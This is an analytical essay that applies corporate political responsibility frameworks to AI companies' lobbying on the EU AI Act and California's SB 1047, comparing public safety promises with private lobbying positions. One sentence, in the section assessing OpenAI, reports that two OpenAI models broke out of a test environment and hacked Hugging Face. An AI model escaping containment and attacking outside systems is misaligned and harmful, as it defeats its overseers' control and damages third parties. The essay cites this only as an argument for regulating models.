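# Corporate political responsibility and the lobbying of AI companies

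## What corporate political responsibility asks of a company

Corporate political responsibility (CPR) is the idea that a company should answer for its political activity as well as its operations. It grew out of corporate social responsibility (CSR), which covers what a company does for society or the environment beyond what the law requires. For example, a company's cuts to its own emissions fall under CSR, while its lobbying for or against a law that would make all companies cut theirs falls under CPR. Business scholars developed the idea with climate policy in mind, but it applies readily to companies that build advanced AI, because they publish safety promises and also lobby on the laws that would bind them.

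By 2018 four-fifths of the world's 500 largest companies issued sustainability reports. Lyon, Delmas and colleagues (2018), in *CSR Needs CPR*, objected that sustainability metrics mostly ignored lobbying, which may be a company's greatest effect on the environment. Their main example came from Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democratic US senator, who wrote that oil company executives professed to support a price on carbon while their lobbying presence in Congress was "100% opposed to any action". He singled out the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, and suspected a "double game" in which public statements won credibility while quiet lobbying killed climate bills. In the article's second example, the chief executives of Dow Chemical and Corning signed an open letter urging the United States to stay in the Paris climate agreement, while supporting a lobbying group that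 was pressing the government to leave it.

### The definition, and where it stops

Lyon and colleagues defined corporate political responsibility as a firm disclosing its political activities and advocating public policies that benefit society and the environment. Political activity includes much more than lobbying. They counted at least nine channels, including think tanks, front groups, trade associations, super PACs (US committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections) and seats on government advisory committees.

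The article made three requests of managers. A company should disclose all its political activity, including the parts that US law allows it to hide. Its political activity should also fit its public statements and its CSR work, so a firm that is shrinking its own carbon footprint should back laws that require every firm to do the same. Finally, it should support policies that let it act responsibly without falling behind its rivals. A firm that pays to clean up its pollution is at a disadvantage if its competitors don't, and a rule that binds all of them removes that disadvantage. CPR writers use "alignment" to mean the fit between a company's political activity and its promises. In AI, the word refers to making systems pursue the goals their makers intend, so "consistency" is the clearer term for AI companies.

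Some companies had already acted this way. In 1999, Ford left the Global Climate Coalition, an industry group that rejected climate science. In 2007, a coalition of corporations and environmental groups began lobbying for a mandatory cap-and-trade system, and in 2009 the House of Representatives passed a bill based on its proposals.

Lyon and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect firms to support policies that put them at a significant financial disadvantage. A coal company would not have to support an end to coal mining, nor an oil company restrictions on fracking. But one might reasonably ask the oil company to support limits on greenhouse gas emissions from fracking, because the environment would benefit and the extra operating cost would be marginal. This concession makes CPR easier for a board to accept, but it also means that CPR requires little more than openness and consistency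 where the company's interests conflict most with the public's. It also leaves the company to decide, at least initially, which costs are significant.

Thomas Lyon, the article's lead author, later divided the idea into three tiers in *The Meaning of Corporate Political Responsibility* (2023). Transparency concerns whether a firm tells the relevant people what it does in politics. Accountability concerns whether its political activity fits its values and its commitments to the people it affects. Responsibility, the top tier, concerns whether the activity supports "the systems on which markets, society and life depend".

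That last phrase is vague, and Lyon defined it using the market-failures approach of the philosopher Joseph Heath. Heath justifies tolerating the pursuit of profit on the grounds that, in competitive markets, it raises the welfare of society as a whole. This justification weakens where markets fail, as when one firm dominates, a transaction puts costs on outsiders (an externality), nobody can charge for a public good, or one side knows much more than the other. Profit-seeking firms therefore have a responsibility to support the conditions that keep markets competitive and to avoid political activity that makes market failures worse.

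The most detailed version is a set of guidelines that business leaders developed from 2021 at the University of Michigan's Erb Institute. *The Erb Principles for Corporate Political Responsibility* (Lyon and Doty, 2023) presents them under four headings: the three tiers, plus legitimacy. Legitimacy requires that political activity using company resources reflect the company's views, not an individual manager's, and that nobody pressure employees to join in. The company must also have an authentic basis for taking part, which means that it contributed to the problem, that the problem affects its business or commitments, or that the problem threatens basic systems and the company can help. The wording covers company resources and management authority, so an executive's donation from private wealth appears to fall outside it.

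Under the Erb Principles, a company is also accountable for what trade associations and other third parties do on its behalf. It should report what it spends through them and act when their positions contradict its own. An oil company, for example, would be accountable for the American Petroleum Institute's lobbying on its behalf. Contributions to policy-making should be "made in good faith, based on evidence", and respect independent, peer-reviewed science. The principles are voluntary, and the taskforce asked supporters to begin with a concrete step, such as adopting a reporting standard or barring the use of company funds in elections.

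### Who writes the rules of the game

Milton Friedman made the classic argument against asking any of this of a company. In 1970 the Chicago economist wrote that the only social responsibility of business is to increase its profits while keeping within "the rules of the game". He argued that executives have no special expertise in social welfare and should leave it to politicians. Lyon and Doty grant that this argument is powerful if business plays no part in shaping the rules. But American business plays a large part, spending roughly $2.6 billion a year on lobbying by Lyon and colleagues' estimate. Robert Reich, from the other end of the political spectrum, advised companies to respect the political process by keeping out of it. Lyon and colleagues found this idea appealing but unrealistic, since the US Supreme Court has affirmed that companies have a right to take part.

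Luigi Zingales, an economist at the University of Chicago and its Stigler Center, took up a harder form of the problem in ProMarket's *Does a CEO Have a Duty to Lobby?* (2016). If managers must maximize shareholder value, and lobbying raises it, they would seem to have a duty to lobby. The best economic defense of that conclusion is Gary Becker's argument that competition among lobbies leads to efficient outcomes. For instance, Google lobbies for net neutrality, the rule that internet providers treat all traffic alike, and telecom companies lobby against it, so each side limits the other's influence and legislators hear both cases.

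Becker's result needs two conditions, and Zingales thought that neither holds in practice. The first is that competing interests are equally able to organize and pay for their lobbying. Mancur Olson had shown why they are not. When a harm is spread over many people, each has little reason to act, so citizens who want clean water have a harder time lobbying Congress than the chemical companies that pollute the water. The second condition is that lobbying consists entirely of giving legislators information. Some of it does, but lobbying that buys influence resembles an arms race, in which the money is wasted and the strongest player may win whatever the merits of its claim. Zingales concluded that there can be no economic duty to lobby, at least none based on sound principles.

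Zingales also cited Friedman in support, reading him as assuming that "the basic rules" were off limits to firms. That reading is open to doubt because, as Lorenzo Albertini pointed out in a comment under the ProMarket article, the rules of the game almost never forbid lobbying, so a company that lobbies is still playing within them. But the case against Becker does not depend on what Friedman meant.

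In his later lecture slides, *Corporate Democracy* (2024), Zingales called the problem a "short circuit". Friedman tells firms to maximize profits under the rules. His colleague George Stigler observed that powerful incumbents change the rules to maximize profits, a process now known as regulatory capture. A powerful firm that does both maximizes profits with no rules at all. Zingales calls the wider loop, in which money buys political power that then makes more money, the "Medici vicious circle". Private prison companies earn more when sentences are longer, and he asks whether their managers therefore have a duty to lobby for longer sentences.

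The slides include a simple model of when shareholders would object to lobbying. Distorting a regulation earns a company a profit δ and costs society h, so the lobbying is inefficient whenever h is greater than δ. A shareholder who owns a fraction s of the company gains sδ and suffers only part of the harm, λh. A selfish shareholder therefore opposes the lobbying only if λh is greater than sδ. If the lobbying earns $10 million and costs the public $100 million, a selfish owner of 1 percent gains $100,000 and opposes it only if their own part of the harm exceeds that amount. Shareholders who care even slightly about others, and who spread their money over many companies, would vote more like a social planner. Zingales doubts that they would vote, since almost half of Americans do not vote for president, and suggests randomly selected assemblies of investors to guide how large mutual funds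 vote.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent about $17 million a year on lobbying when the ProMarket article appeared, a small sum for a company worth $515 billion. Zingales answered the objection that lobbying is too small to matter by saying that the figure rests on a narrow definition, and that much corporate advertising, philanthropy and help to candidates serves the same end. The article offered two remedies. The first was a progressive tax on lobbying expenditure, which would fall hardest on the biggest spenders, with vouchers passing the proceeds to public interest groups that cannot match their spending. The second was naming and shaming. Zingales reasoned that most people accept a company's lobbying against a tax that singles it out unfairly, but many would balk at lobbying to keep an unjustified loophole, so exposure could build a norm about what is acceptable. CPR relies on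 the same mechanism, which works only if somebody knows which side the company took.

### Four questions to put to a company

From these texts one can draw four questions about a company's stand on a particular law:

1. Is the political position disclosed?
2. Does it fit the company's earlier promises?
3. Is it argued in good faith, with an alternative the company then supports?
4. Does it reduce the costs that others bear?

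They are a practical version of the framework, and no CPR text states them in these words. Disclosure and consistency come directly from the 2018 requests and from Lyon's two lower tiers. The demand for good faith comes from the Erb Principles. The part about an alternative is an inference from CPR's request that companies advocate beneficial policies. A company that favors regulation in general but opposes every bill on offer has not done that. The question about costs condenses the market-failure test and the Erb Principles' call for "minimizing costs externalized to other stakeholders" into a form that can be applied to a single bill.

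Schneider and Dolan, who worked with the Erb Institute on the launch of its project, turned the framework into a different set of questions, one for each Erb heading. They applied two of them to Norfolk Southern, the railroad whose train derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, in 2023. An executive had told analysts that "even one serious incident is too many", while the company lobbied hard against federal rail safety rules. Their question about legitimacy is less useful for AI companies, because a company that builds AI systems plainly has an authentic basis for taking part in debates about AI law.

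The oil companies in Whitehouse's account do badly on all four. They supported a carbon price publicly but lobbied quietly. US disclosure rules made them report how much they spent on an issue but not which policies they supported, and the trade association further distanced each company from the position. If Whitehouse described the lobbying correctly, they fail on consistency. The "double game" is Whitehouse's inference about motive, but the mismatch between statement and lobbying would be a fault even if the executives' statements were sincere.

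On good faith, the companies had an alternative, the carbon price, but did not support it where their support would have made a difference. Lyon adds that companies such as Exxon funded think tanks that spread doubt about climate change, which violates the Erb standard on evidence. On costs, burning oil harms people who neither bought nor sold it, and lobbying that blocks a carbon price leaves those people to bear the harm.

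The 2018 concession complicates that last answer. A carbon price might cost an oil company a significant amount, and a company that openly opposed one would not have done anything Lyon and colleagues call unreasonable. The strongest point against these companies is that they said they supported a carbon price. Whitehouse's charge is also a political opponent's accusation against a whole industry, and a finding against any one company would need evidence from that company's own record.

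### Who decides which policies are good

One objection is that people disagree about which policies serve the public, so "responsible" lobbying is whatever lobbying the speaker supports. Lyon and colleagues agreed that reasonable people differ over policy. They gave the example of rules favoring rooftop solar panels, which may not help because the panels can make the electric grid harder to manage. They wanted activists and investors to monitor corporate political action and argue over what counts as corporate political responsibility, as they already do over what counts as corporate social responsibility.

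This answer works well for half of the framework, because observers can check whether a company disclosed its position and whether that position matches its promises without judging the law's merits. For the question about costs, it amounts to a concession, because each observer is left to apply their own standard.

Lyon went further in 2023. Some customers think it irresponsible for a company to support climate policy and others think it irresponsible not to, but Lyon dismissed the idea that this disagreement settles the matter as a "facile 'post-truth' position". Market failure supplies a standard that does not depend on customers' politics, and it narrows the dispute from what people value to whether a cost falls on outsiders and how large it is. But fixing one market failure can worsen another. A safety law may reduce a cost to the public but burden small firms so heavily that it entrenches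 the large ones. Heath's test counts both failures against a company that lobbies for the wrong side, but it provides no way to weigh them. Lyon concedes that work on the top tier has to go issue by issue, and chose climate change as the example because a rich literature on it already existed. The size of the risks from the most capable AI models is much more contested, so answers to the fourth question will be less certain for AI than for oil.

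### Ratings, and the AI Safety Index

Corporate political responsibility requires someone to assess companies' political activity, and in 2018 hardly anyone did. Lyon and colleagues reviewed the ratings that investors use to judge companies' social and environmental records. None of the measures in MSCI's system explicitly mentioned political action. Sustainalytics recorded the total value of a company's political contributions but not its positions on the issues. An index from the Center for Political Accountability and the Wharton School rated the S&P 500 on election spending but left out lobbying. The main exception was Vigeo Eiris, a European agency that had announced in 2010 that it would rate the transparency and integrity of lobbying. It looked at whether a company published the positions it took with public authorities, and at scandals and criticism over its lobbying. In its first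 report, in 2013, the agency called the general level of disclosure "predictably weak".

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the closest instrument for AI companies. It is published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The Summer 2026 edition, published in July, was still current on the institute's site in early December. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains, using evidence up to June 3, 2026. Staff compile the evidence on each company, and a panel of seven outside experts uses it to assign letter grades.

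One indicator, "Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations", deals with political activity. Its evidence includes public statements, consultation responses, testimony and membership of trade associations that lobby on safety, so the index, like the Erb Principles, covers more than what a company says in its own name. Reviewers do not grade this indicator separately. They grade the information-sharing domain as a whole and choose their own weights for its ten indicators, which also include whether a company publishes the standing instructions it gives its models. If they weighted the ten equally, policy engagement would make up a sixtieth of a company's overall grade.

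The domain grades therefore reveal little about lobbying. Anthropic received a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B-, Meta a D+, and the other five companies a D or D-. The written findings are more useful. They describe OpenAI and Google DeepMind as more hostile than Anthropic to safety regulation, with stances that are at times complicated. They also report that leaders' reassuring messages at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI do not match the companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. The Future of Life Institute advises both OpenAI and Google DeepMind to bring their public-policy positions into line with their stated safety commitments, which is nearly the same as the 2018 request for consistency.

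The index favors stronger safety regulation, while CPR leaves open whether a given rule is a good one. The index reserves an A for a company that "publicly and legislatively advocates for stronger safety and accountability standards", and it gives an F for messaging that "actively undermines safety regulation". At least one panelist, Sneha Revanur, also leads a group that campaigns for AI regulation. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, argues that some large companies use exaggerated fears about AI to lobby for rules that would lock out smaller competitors. Mensch has an obvious interest in saying so, but if he were right about a particular law, a company could lose marks for opposing it even if Heath would respect its reasons.

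The Future of Life Institute can base the index's grades only on the public record, and it acknowledges that it cannot independently verify companies' claims. The index is also inconsistent about OpenAI's position on SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier models. The evidence sheet lists "No public stance", while the summary of the reviewers' findings says the company opposed it. The letters and submissions a company sent to lawmakers are better evidence of what it asked for than its grade.

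## What AI companies said in public and in private about the EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, a year and a half before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The law would regulate AI by its use, banning a few applications, putting strict duties on "high-risk" ones such as software that screens job applicants, and leaving most others alone. This design followed a 2020 white paper in which, according to *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act* (2023), the Commission judged risk by sector and intended use. But a general-purpose model has no single intended use. GPT-3, the language model OpenAI was selling in 2022, could summarize a novel or rank job applicants. Lawmakers therefore had to decide whether to impose duties on the developers of such models for the models themselves, or only on companies that built high-risk products with them.

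The US government sided with the developers. Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022) quotes its warning that suppliers of general-purpose AI may have "limited visibility" of how customers use it, which would make risk-management duties burdensome and sometimes impossible to meet. By contrast, *Byte by byte* (2023), by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, argues that developers escape a law that covers only uses, even though biases in a model's training data can pass into the products other companies build on it. Both arguments have some force, because the developer knows how it trained the model and the customer knows what the model is for. A law that puts every duty on one of them will require information that company cannot have.

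### OpenAI's paper and Altman's call for regulation

Much of what the public knows about OpenAI's lobbying on the Act comes from *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023), a TIME article based on documents from freedom of information requests to the European Commission. Three OpenAI employees first met Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022. According to the official record, they were worried that the law would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default. A Commission source told Perrigo that the employees did not say what good regulation would look like.

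In September 2022, OpenAI sent officials a seven-page white paper. The company welcomed the Act and wrote, "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system", but acknowledged that customers could use it in high-risk ways. It described its own safeguards as "industry-leading" and asked for changes to four parts of the draft.

On May 16, 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a US Senate subcommittee for AI regulation. He proposed an agency that would license the most powerful AI systems and could revoke those licenses. GeekWire reported that he wanted oversight to focus on the few companies able to train the largest models, including OpenAI.

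On May 24, 2023, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the AI Act but would "cease operating" in Europe if it could not. According to Gizmodo, he was concerned that the draft could classify both ChatGPT and GPT-4 as high-risk. He withdrew the warning two days later, as DW reported in *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023). By April, the European Parliament's negotiators had already deleted the entry that made general-purpose systems high-risk, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023). But the Council, which represents the member states, still wanted to apply some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems.

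TIME published the white paper on June 20. OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its comments and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI. Perrigo reported that several of OpenAI's requests appeared in the "final text", but that text was the position Parliament had approved on June 14, before negotiations with the Council. The Act the EU adopted in 2024 is a better test of what OpenAI obtained.

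| What OpenAI asked for in 2022 | What the adopted Act contains |
|---|---|
| Exempt a general-purpose system from high-risk status if its provider rules out high-risk uses, checks periodically for misuse and takes reasonable steps against it | No system is high-risk merely for being general-purpose, but developers of general-purpose models have separate duties |
| Drop a clause that made systems high-risk if their output could pass for human work, and rely on labeling rules | The clause is gone, and labeling rules cover such output |
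| Allow safety updates without a new conformity assessment (the check that a high-risk system meets the law's requirements) | No general exception for safety updates, though changes planned in the first assessment do not require a new one |
| Limit the education and employment categories to systems with a material effect on people's opportunities | Both categories remain, with an exception for many systems that do not materially influence decisions |

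OpenAI got all of its second request and most of its fourth. It got only half of its first, because the Act created duties for models that the white paper had not proposed. A spokesperson told Perrigo that the company supported the late addition of "foundation models", meaning powerful models trained on large quantities of data, as a separate category. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, who read the paper for TIME, concluded, "They got what they asked for." OpenAI may not have caused the changes, since Microsoft and Google, which had far larger lobbying operations, wanted much the same.

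### Google, Microsoft, Meta and the European startups

Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held between the start of 2023 and that autumn. Of these, 84 were with industry and trade associations, 12 with civil society groups, and one with academics. Through requests to the Swedish government, the Observatory also obtained position papers that Google, Microsoft and Meta had given to member states during the final negotiations.

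In September 2023, Google wrote that the law should cover only the most capable foundation models, and only "when they are deployed for high-risk uses". Microsoft wanted to delete references to independent experts and to exempt models that a company had not put on the market. Meta sent a 134-page table of the three EU institutions' versions of the law, with a fourth column, "Meta's suggestion", containing new wording for dozens of provisions. All three companies opposed a duty to disclose copyrighted training material.

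The companies did not agree on everything. On October 13, Microsoft asked lawmakers to regulate only the most capable category of models. Four days later, the press reported that negotiators were considering a special tier for these models. Google asked negotiators to reject that tier. Corporate Europe Observatory openly opposes these companies, and its claims about what changed the law are weaker than its evidence of what the companies asked for. It published the papers in full, so readers can check the quotations.

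Two much smaller companies made the decisive push, according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024). Mistral, a French startup founded that spring, had 22 employees. Its adviser Cédric O, a former French secretary of state for digital affairs, helped organize an open letter in which 150 European companies warned that the Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness. Germany's Aleph Alpha met with ministers and state secretaries twelve times between June and November 2023. In lobbying papers obtained by the watchdog LobbyControl, the company insisted that the law should regulate applications and not models, and the German government adopted that position.

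By November, France, Germany and Italy were reportedly resisting any regulation of foundation models, and Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting. The December deal kept some duties for foundation models but removed most of what Parliament had proposed. Developers would have to meet transparency rules, and only models above a computing-power threshold would face heavier duties. In March 2024, Corporate Europe Observatory wrote that GPT-4 was the only model above that threshold. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the final Act "perfectly manageable".

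Altman's criticisms, O's letter and the German government's general position were public at the time. Document requests revealed the specific amendments that OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta wanted, as well as the minutes of a March 2023 meeting in which Microsoft urged the Commission to regulate applications rather than the technology. Much of the lobbying of Parliament remains unknown because freedom of information requests do not cover individual members' meetings. The Future of Life Institute found no public information on Anthropic's position on the Act, which is not evidence that the company lobbied against it but does mean that it cannot be credited with disclosure.

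### The Code of Practice and the start of enforcement

The duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. All developers of these models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also address systemic risks. These include cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control, Xinhua reported in *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

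A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply. Its chapters on transparency and copyright cover the duties of all developers, and its safety and security chapter covers those for the most advanced models. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and Aleph Alpha among the signatories.

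Meta refused to sign the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said publicly that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Months earlier, Meta had called a draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper quoted in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. Its public and private positions matched. Under CPR, this consistency counts in a company's favor even when the position is unpopular. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. According to The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, xAI said that it "supports AI safety" but that other parts of the Act and the Code would harm innovation and the copyright provisions went too far.

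Signing the code of practice is a meaningful commitment, because a signatory accepts a detailed public standard against which regulators can judge it. But signing was also in the companies' interest, since signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). A company that refuses to sign must still obey the Act and prove its compliance in some other way.

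On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's duties on AI models. It can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a developer up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

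### Who wanted the high-risk rules postponed

In July 2026 an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the Act's rules on high-risk uses to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU laws already regulate. It did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models, so the delay mainly helped companies that make or use AI systems for purposes such as hiring and education.

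European companies had lobbied openly for a delay. Sifted's *Mistral, Black Forest Labs join calls to pause AI Act* (2025) described a public letter in which more than 45 business leaders asked for a two-year "clock stop" on the Act. In late April 2026, a group including Mistral, ASML, SAP and Siemens met the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, and negotiators reached a provisional deal on May 7. The Next Web's *Europe's biggest tech CEOs have formed a standing lobby group* noted the timing but added that Germany had independently been pushing for lighter rules. The meeting can't have prompted the proposal, because Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl (2026) had already analyzed it in January, arguing article by article that it reflected the demands of large technology companies.

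The postponement weakens an argument that many developers had made since 2022, that the strictest duties should apply to high-risk uses. OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Aleph Alpha all made this argument. The EU has now delayed the duties on high-risk uses, while the duties on models, which several of these companies tried to limit, are in force.

### OpenAI and Mistral under the four questions

OpenAI does poorly on disclosure. It told officials which clauses it wanted changed, and the public learned of this nine months later because a journalist asked for the documents. In London, Altman made clear that he disliked the draft but did not disclose what his company had requested.

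The dates weaken the usual criticism that OpenAI was inconsistent because Altman called for regulation in Washington while the company fought it in Brussels. The white paper came eight months before the Senate hearing and before the safety commitments that OpenAI later made at the White House and in Seoul. The two positions are also compatible, since a company can favor strict licenses for the few most powerful models and still object to a high-risk label for every general-purpose system, including one as limited as GPT-3. The London remarks are harder to defend, because GPT-4 was among the most powerful models of its day and Altman had asked senators to license such models only eight days earlier. Fortune (2025) reported that by May 2025 he was telling the Senate that America needed "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down".

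OpenAI does better on good faith, since its white paper proposed replacement wording for several of the provisions it criticized. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now summarized the paper as "trust us to self-regulate", which is fair insofar as the exemption OpenAI proposed relied on a company's own assessments, with no outside check. But OpenAI later supported a separate category for foundation models and signed the whole Code, so it accepted an alternative to the rule it had opposed.

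OpenAI's proposals would have had mixed effects. Quicker safety updates could protect the public, and using AI to draft exam questions for a teacher to edit poses little risk. However, the proposed exemption would have left more of the burden on OpenAI's customers. The argument that developers have limited visibility into how customers use their models is also weaker for OpenAI than for a developer that lets anyone download its models, because OpenAI ran GPT-3 on its own service and told officials that this allowed it to review customers and stop repeated abuse.

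A later incident strengthened the case for duties on models. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post, as Gao reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026) for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Rules that covered only high-risk products would not have applied, because the models caused the harm during testing.

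Mistral opposed the Act more openly, through O's letter in 2023 and the call for a pause in 2025, but it was less open about its business. MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* reported that the company was negotiating a partnership with Microsoft while it lobbied to soften the law. Mistral's consistency is hard to judge because it was only months old and had made few earlier promises. O had said as a minister in 2022 that "we need more regulation", but Mistral did not yet exist, so this was not a company commitment.

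The Microsoft talks matter more for judging whether Mistral acted in good faith. Mistral had argued that the Act would make a "sovereign" European AI industry impossible, and officials weighing that argument had reason to want to know that a large American company might become Mistral's partner. Green members of Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft. The overlap in dates does not establish that, and a small company may need a large partner to survive. Mistral also joined the call for a pause, which would have covered the duties on models too, just as they were about to take effect. Within weeks it signed the full Code, accepting a public standard for meeting those duties.

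Its best defense is that compliance costs weigh more on a company of 22 people than on Google, so strict rules for every developer could have entrenched the largest ones. That was a good reason to exempt smaller models from the heaviest duties, as the final Act did with its computing threshold, but a weaker reason to oppose binding duties on the largest models, whose developers could afford them.

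## How AI companies' promises compare with their letters on California's SB 1047 and SB 53

OpenAI wrote its white paper for Brussels before it made its safety promises. By the time California considered regulating advanced AI in 2024, however, the largest American developers had already signed two sets of such promises. Their letters to lawmakers show how they responded when the state proposed to turn some of those promises into law.

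### The White House and Seoul commitments

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Nine more companies had joined by July 2024. The signatories promised to test new models, with outside help, for dangers such as assistance with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and to share information about risks with governments and each other. They promised to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals them can run the model. They also promised to reward outsiders who report flaws, publish what each model can and cannot do, help people identify AI-generated audio and images, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change. They intended to keep these promises until regulations on the same issues took effect.

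At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, promised to publish safety frameworks for their most capable models. These frameworks explain how a company tests each generation of models for the ability to cause a catastrophe, and what safeguards it adds when a model passes a risk threshold.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured how well the 16 signatories had kept their commitments. The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and looked for evidence that the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company independently, agreed on 76 percent of the 480 scores, and settled the rest with their co-authors. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic (80),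 Google (77), Microsoft (73), and Meta and Amazon (67 each). The average was 53 percent, and Apple came last with 13 percent.

Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights. Eleven, including Meta, scored zero, and the average was 17 percent. (The paper's results section gives 22.9 percent, but 17 fits the individual scores it reports.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned credit for sharing non-public information with the government, and only they had tested for every type of risk on the White House list.

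A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company kept a promise, not that the company broke it. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report anything publicly, so a company with excellent but secret security would score zero. Other points were easy to earn. Fourteen companies got full marks for labeling AI-generated audio and images, many of them because they made no models that produce either. The scores are better evidence of what companies disclose than of how they behave. They do show that, 17 months after the first companies signed, outsiders could not tell whether most signatories were keeping much of what they had promised.

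### What SB 1047 would have added

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. According to CalMatters (2024), Wiener said the bill was meant to write into law the safety testing that companies had already agreed to. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, which exempted nearly all startups. The table compares the main duties in the version the legislature passed in August with the companies' earlier promises.

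| Duty in SB 1047 | Had companies promised it? |
|---|---|
| Test models for the ability to cause a catastrophe | Yes, to the White House |
| Write, publish and follow a safety plan | Yes, in Seoul |
| Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, and hold back models that pose an unreasonable risk of it | In part, since safety frameworks call for stronger safeguards as risks rise |
| Report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours | In part, since companies had promised to share information with governments |
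| Be able to shut down models under the developer's control | No |
| Hire an outside auditor every year | No, although they had promised some outside testing |
| Face state penalties if a model causes a catastrophe | No |
| Protect employees who report dangers | No |

Wiener's description was accurate for testing and planning but left out the audits and penalties, which would have let the state check on companies and punish them. The bill's liability rules were only partly new. *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* (Kohler and Klaus, 2024) points out that ordinary tort law, which lets people sue over harm caused by carelessness, already requires AI developers to take reasonable care. The bill would have spelled out what that meant for them and allowed the state's attorney general to sue.

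The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reported that Wiener argued for enforcement in hearings by saying that nobody knows who will run these companies in five years or what pressure for profit they will face. His argument did not depend on any company having broken a promise.

### Opposition from OpenAI, Google and Meta

OpenAI (2024) opposed SB 1047 in a letter to Wiener on August 21, ten days before the legislative session ended. It argued mainly that risks such as chemical and biological weapons are matters of national security, which federal agencies, unlike states, have the expertise to handle. It also argued that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and could drive engineers out of California. OpenAI requested no amendments. It listed three bills in Congress that it supported: one to give the US AI Safety Institute legal backing,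 one to widen researchers' access to computing, and one to fund AI education. As OpenAI described them, none would have required a developer to test a model or publish a safety plan.

Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticized "a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That is nearly right, although OpenAI did object to the enforcement powers of the attorney general and a new state board, but only because they were state bodies. The Future of Life Institute instead summarizes the company's position as an objection to requirements such as third-party evaluations and incident reporting, neither of which OpenAI's letter mentions. The difference matters for judging what OpenAI did next, because a later bill without third-party evaluations would still be a state law.

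Google warned lawmakers in a letter, quoted by The Markup, that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. A Reuters explainer, *Big Tech wants AI to be regulated*, attributes much the same warning to Meta and says both companies expressed concerns, while the Future of Life Institute lists Google DeepMind as opposed. No account of Google's letter mentions an amendment that would have won the company's support.

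Meta gave more specific reasons. In June 2024 its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, sent Wiener a five-page letter, which the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quoted at length. Sherman shared the goal of safe development but objected to "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", because there were no accepted benchmarks for the safety tests the bill called for. He also wrote that the bill put unrealistic obligations on companies that, like Meta, let anyone download their models.

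Meta had promised the White House that it would test for many of the same dangers, so it had little ground to object to testing itself. But a legal duty to test adequately is harder to meet than a promise to test, particularly without an agreed standard. The objection became somewhat weaker in August, when lawmakers replaced a requirement to give "reasonable assurance" against catastrophe with the more familiar standard of reasonable care. Meta's point about open models was stronger, because a company that publishes its weights cannot recall them or stop others from removing the safeguards. The shutdown rule covered only models still under the developer's control, but developers could still be liable for what others did with a model. Meta still opposed the bill when it passed.

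### Anthropic's requests and what it got

In its July 23 letter on SB 1047, Anthropic (2024) took a "support if amended" position. It agreed that developers should have safety plans, be honest about them, and have an incentive to make them effective. However, it opposed letting the state penalize a company for an inadequate plan before any harm had occurred, arguing that AI safety was too young a field for regulators to know what worked. Under its alternative, the state would require companies to publish a plan and would punish them for lying about it, but would let them decide what the plan contained. If a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability.

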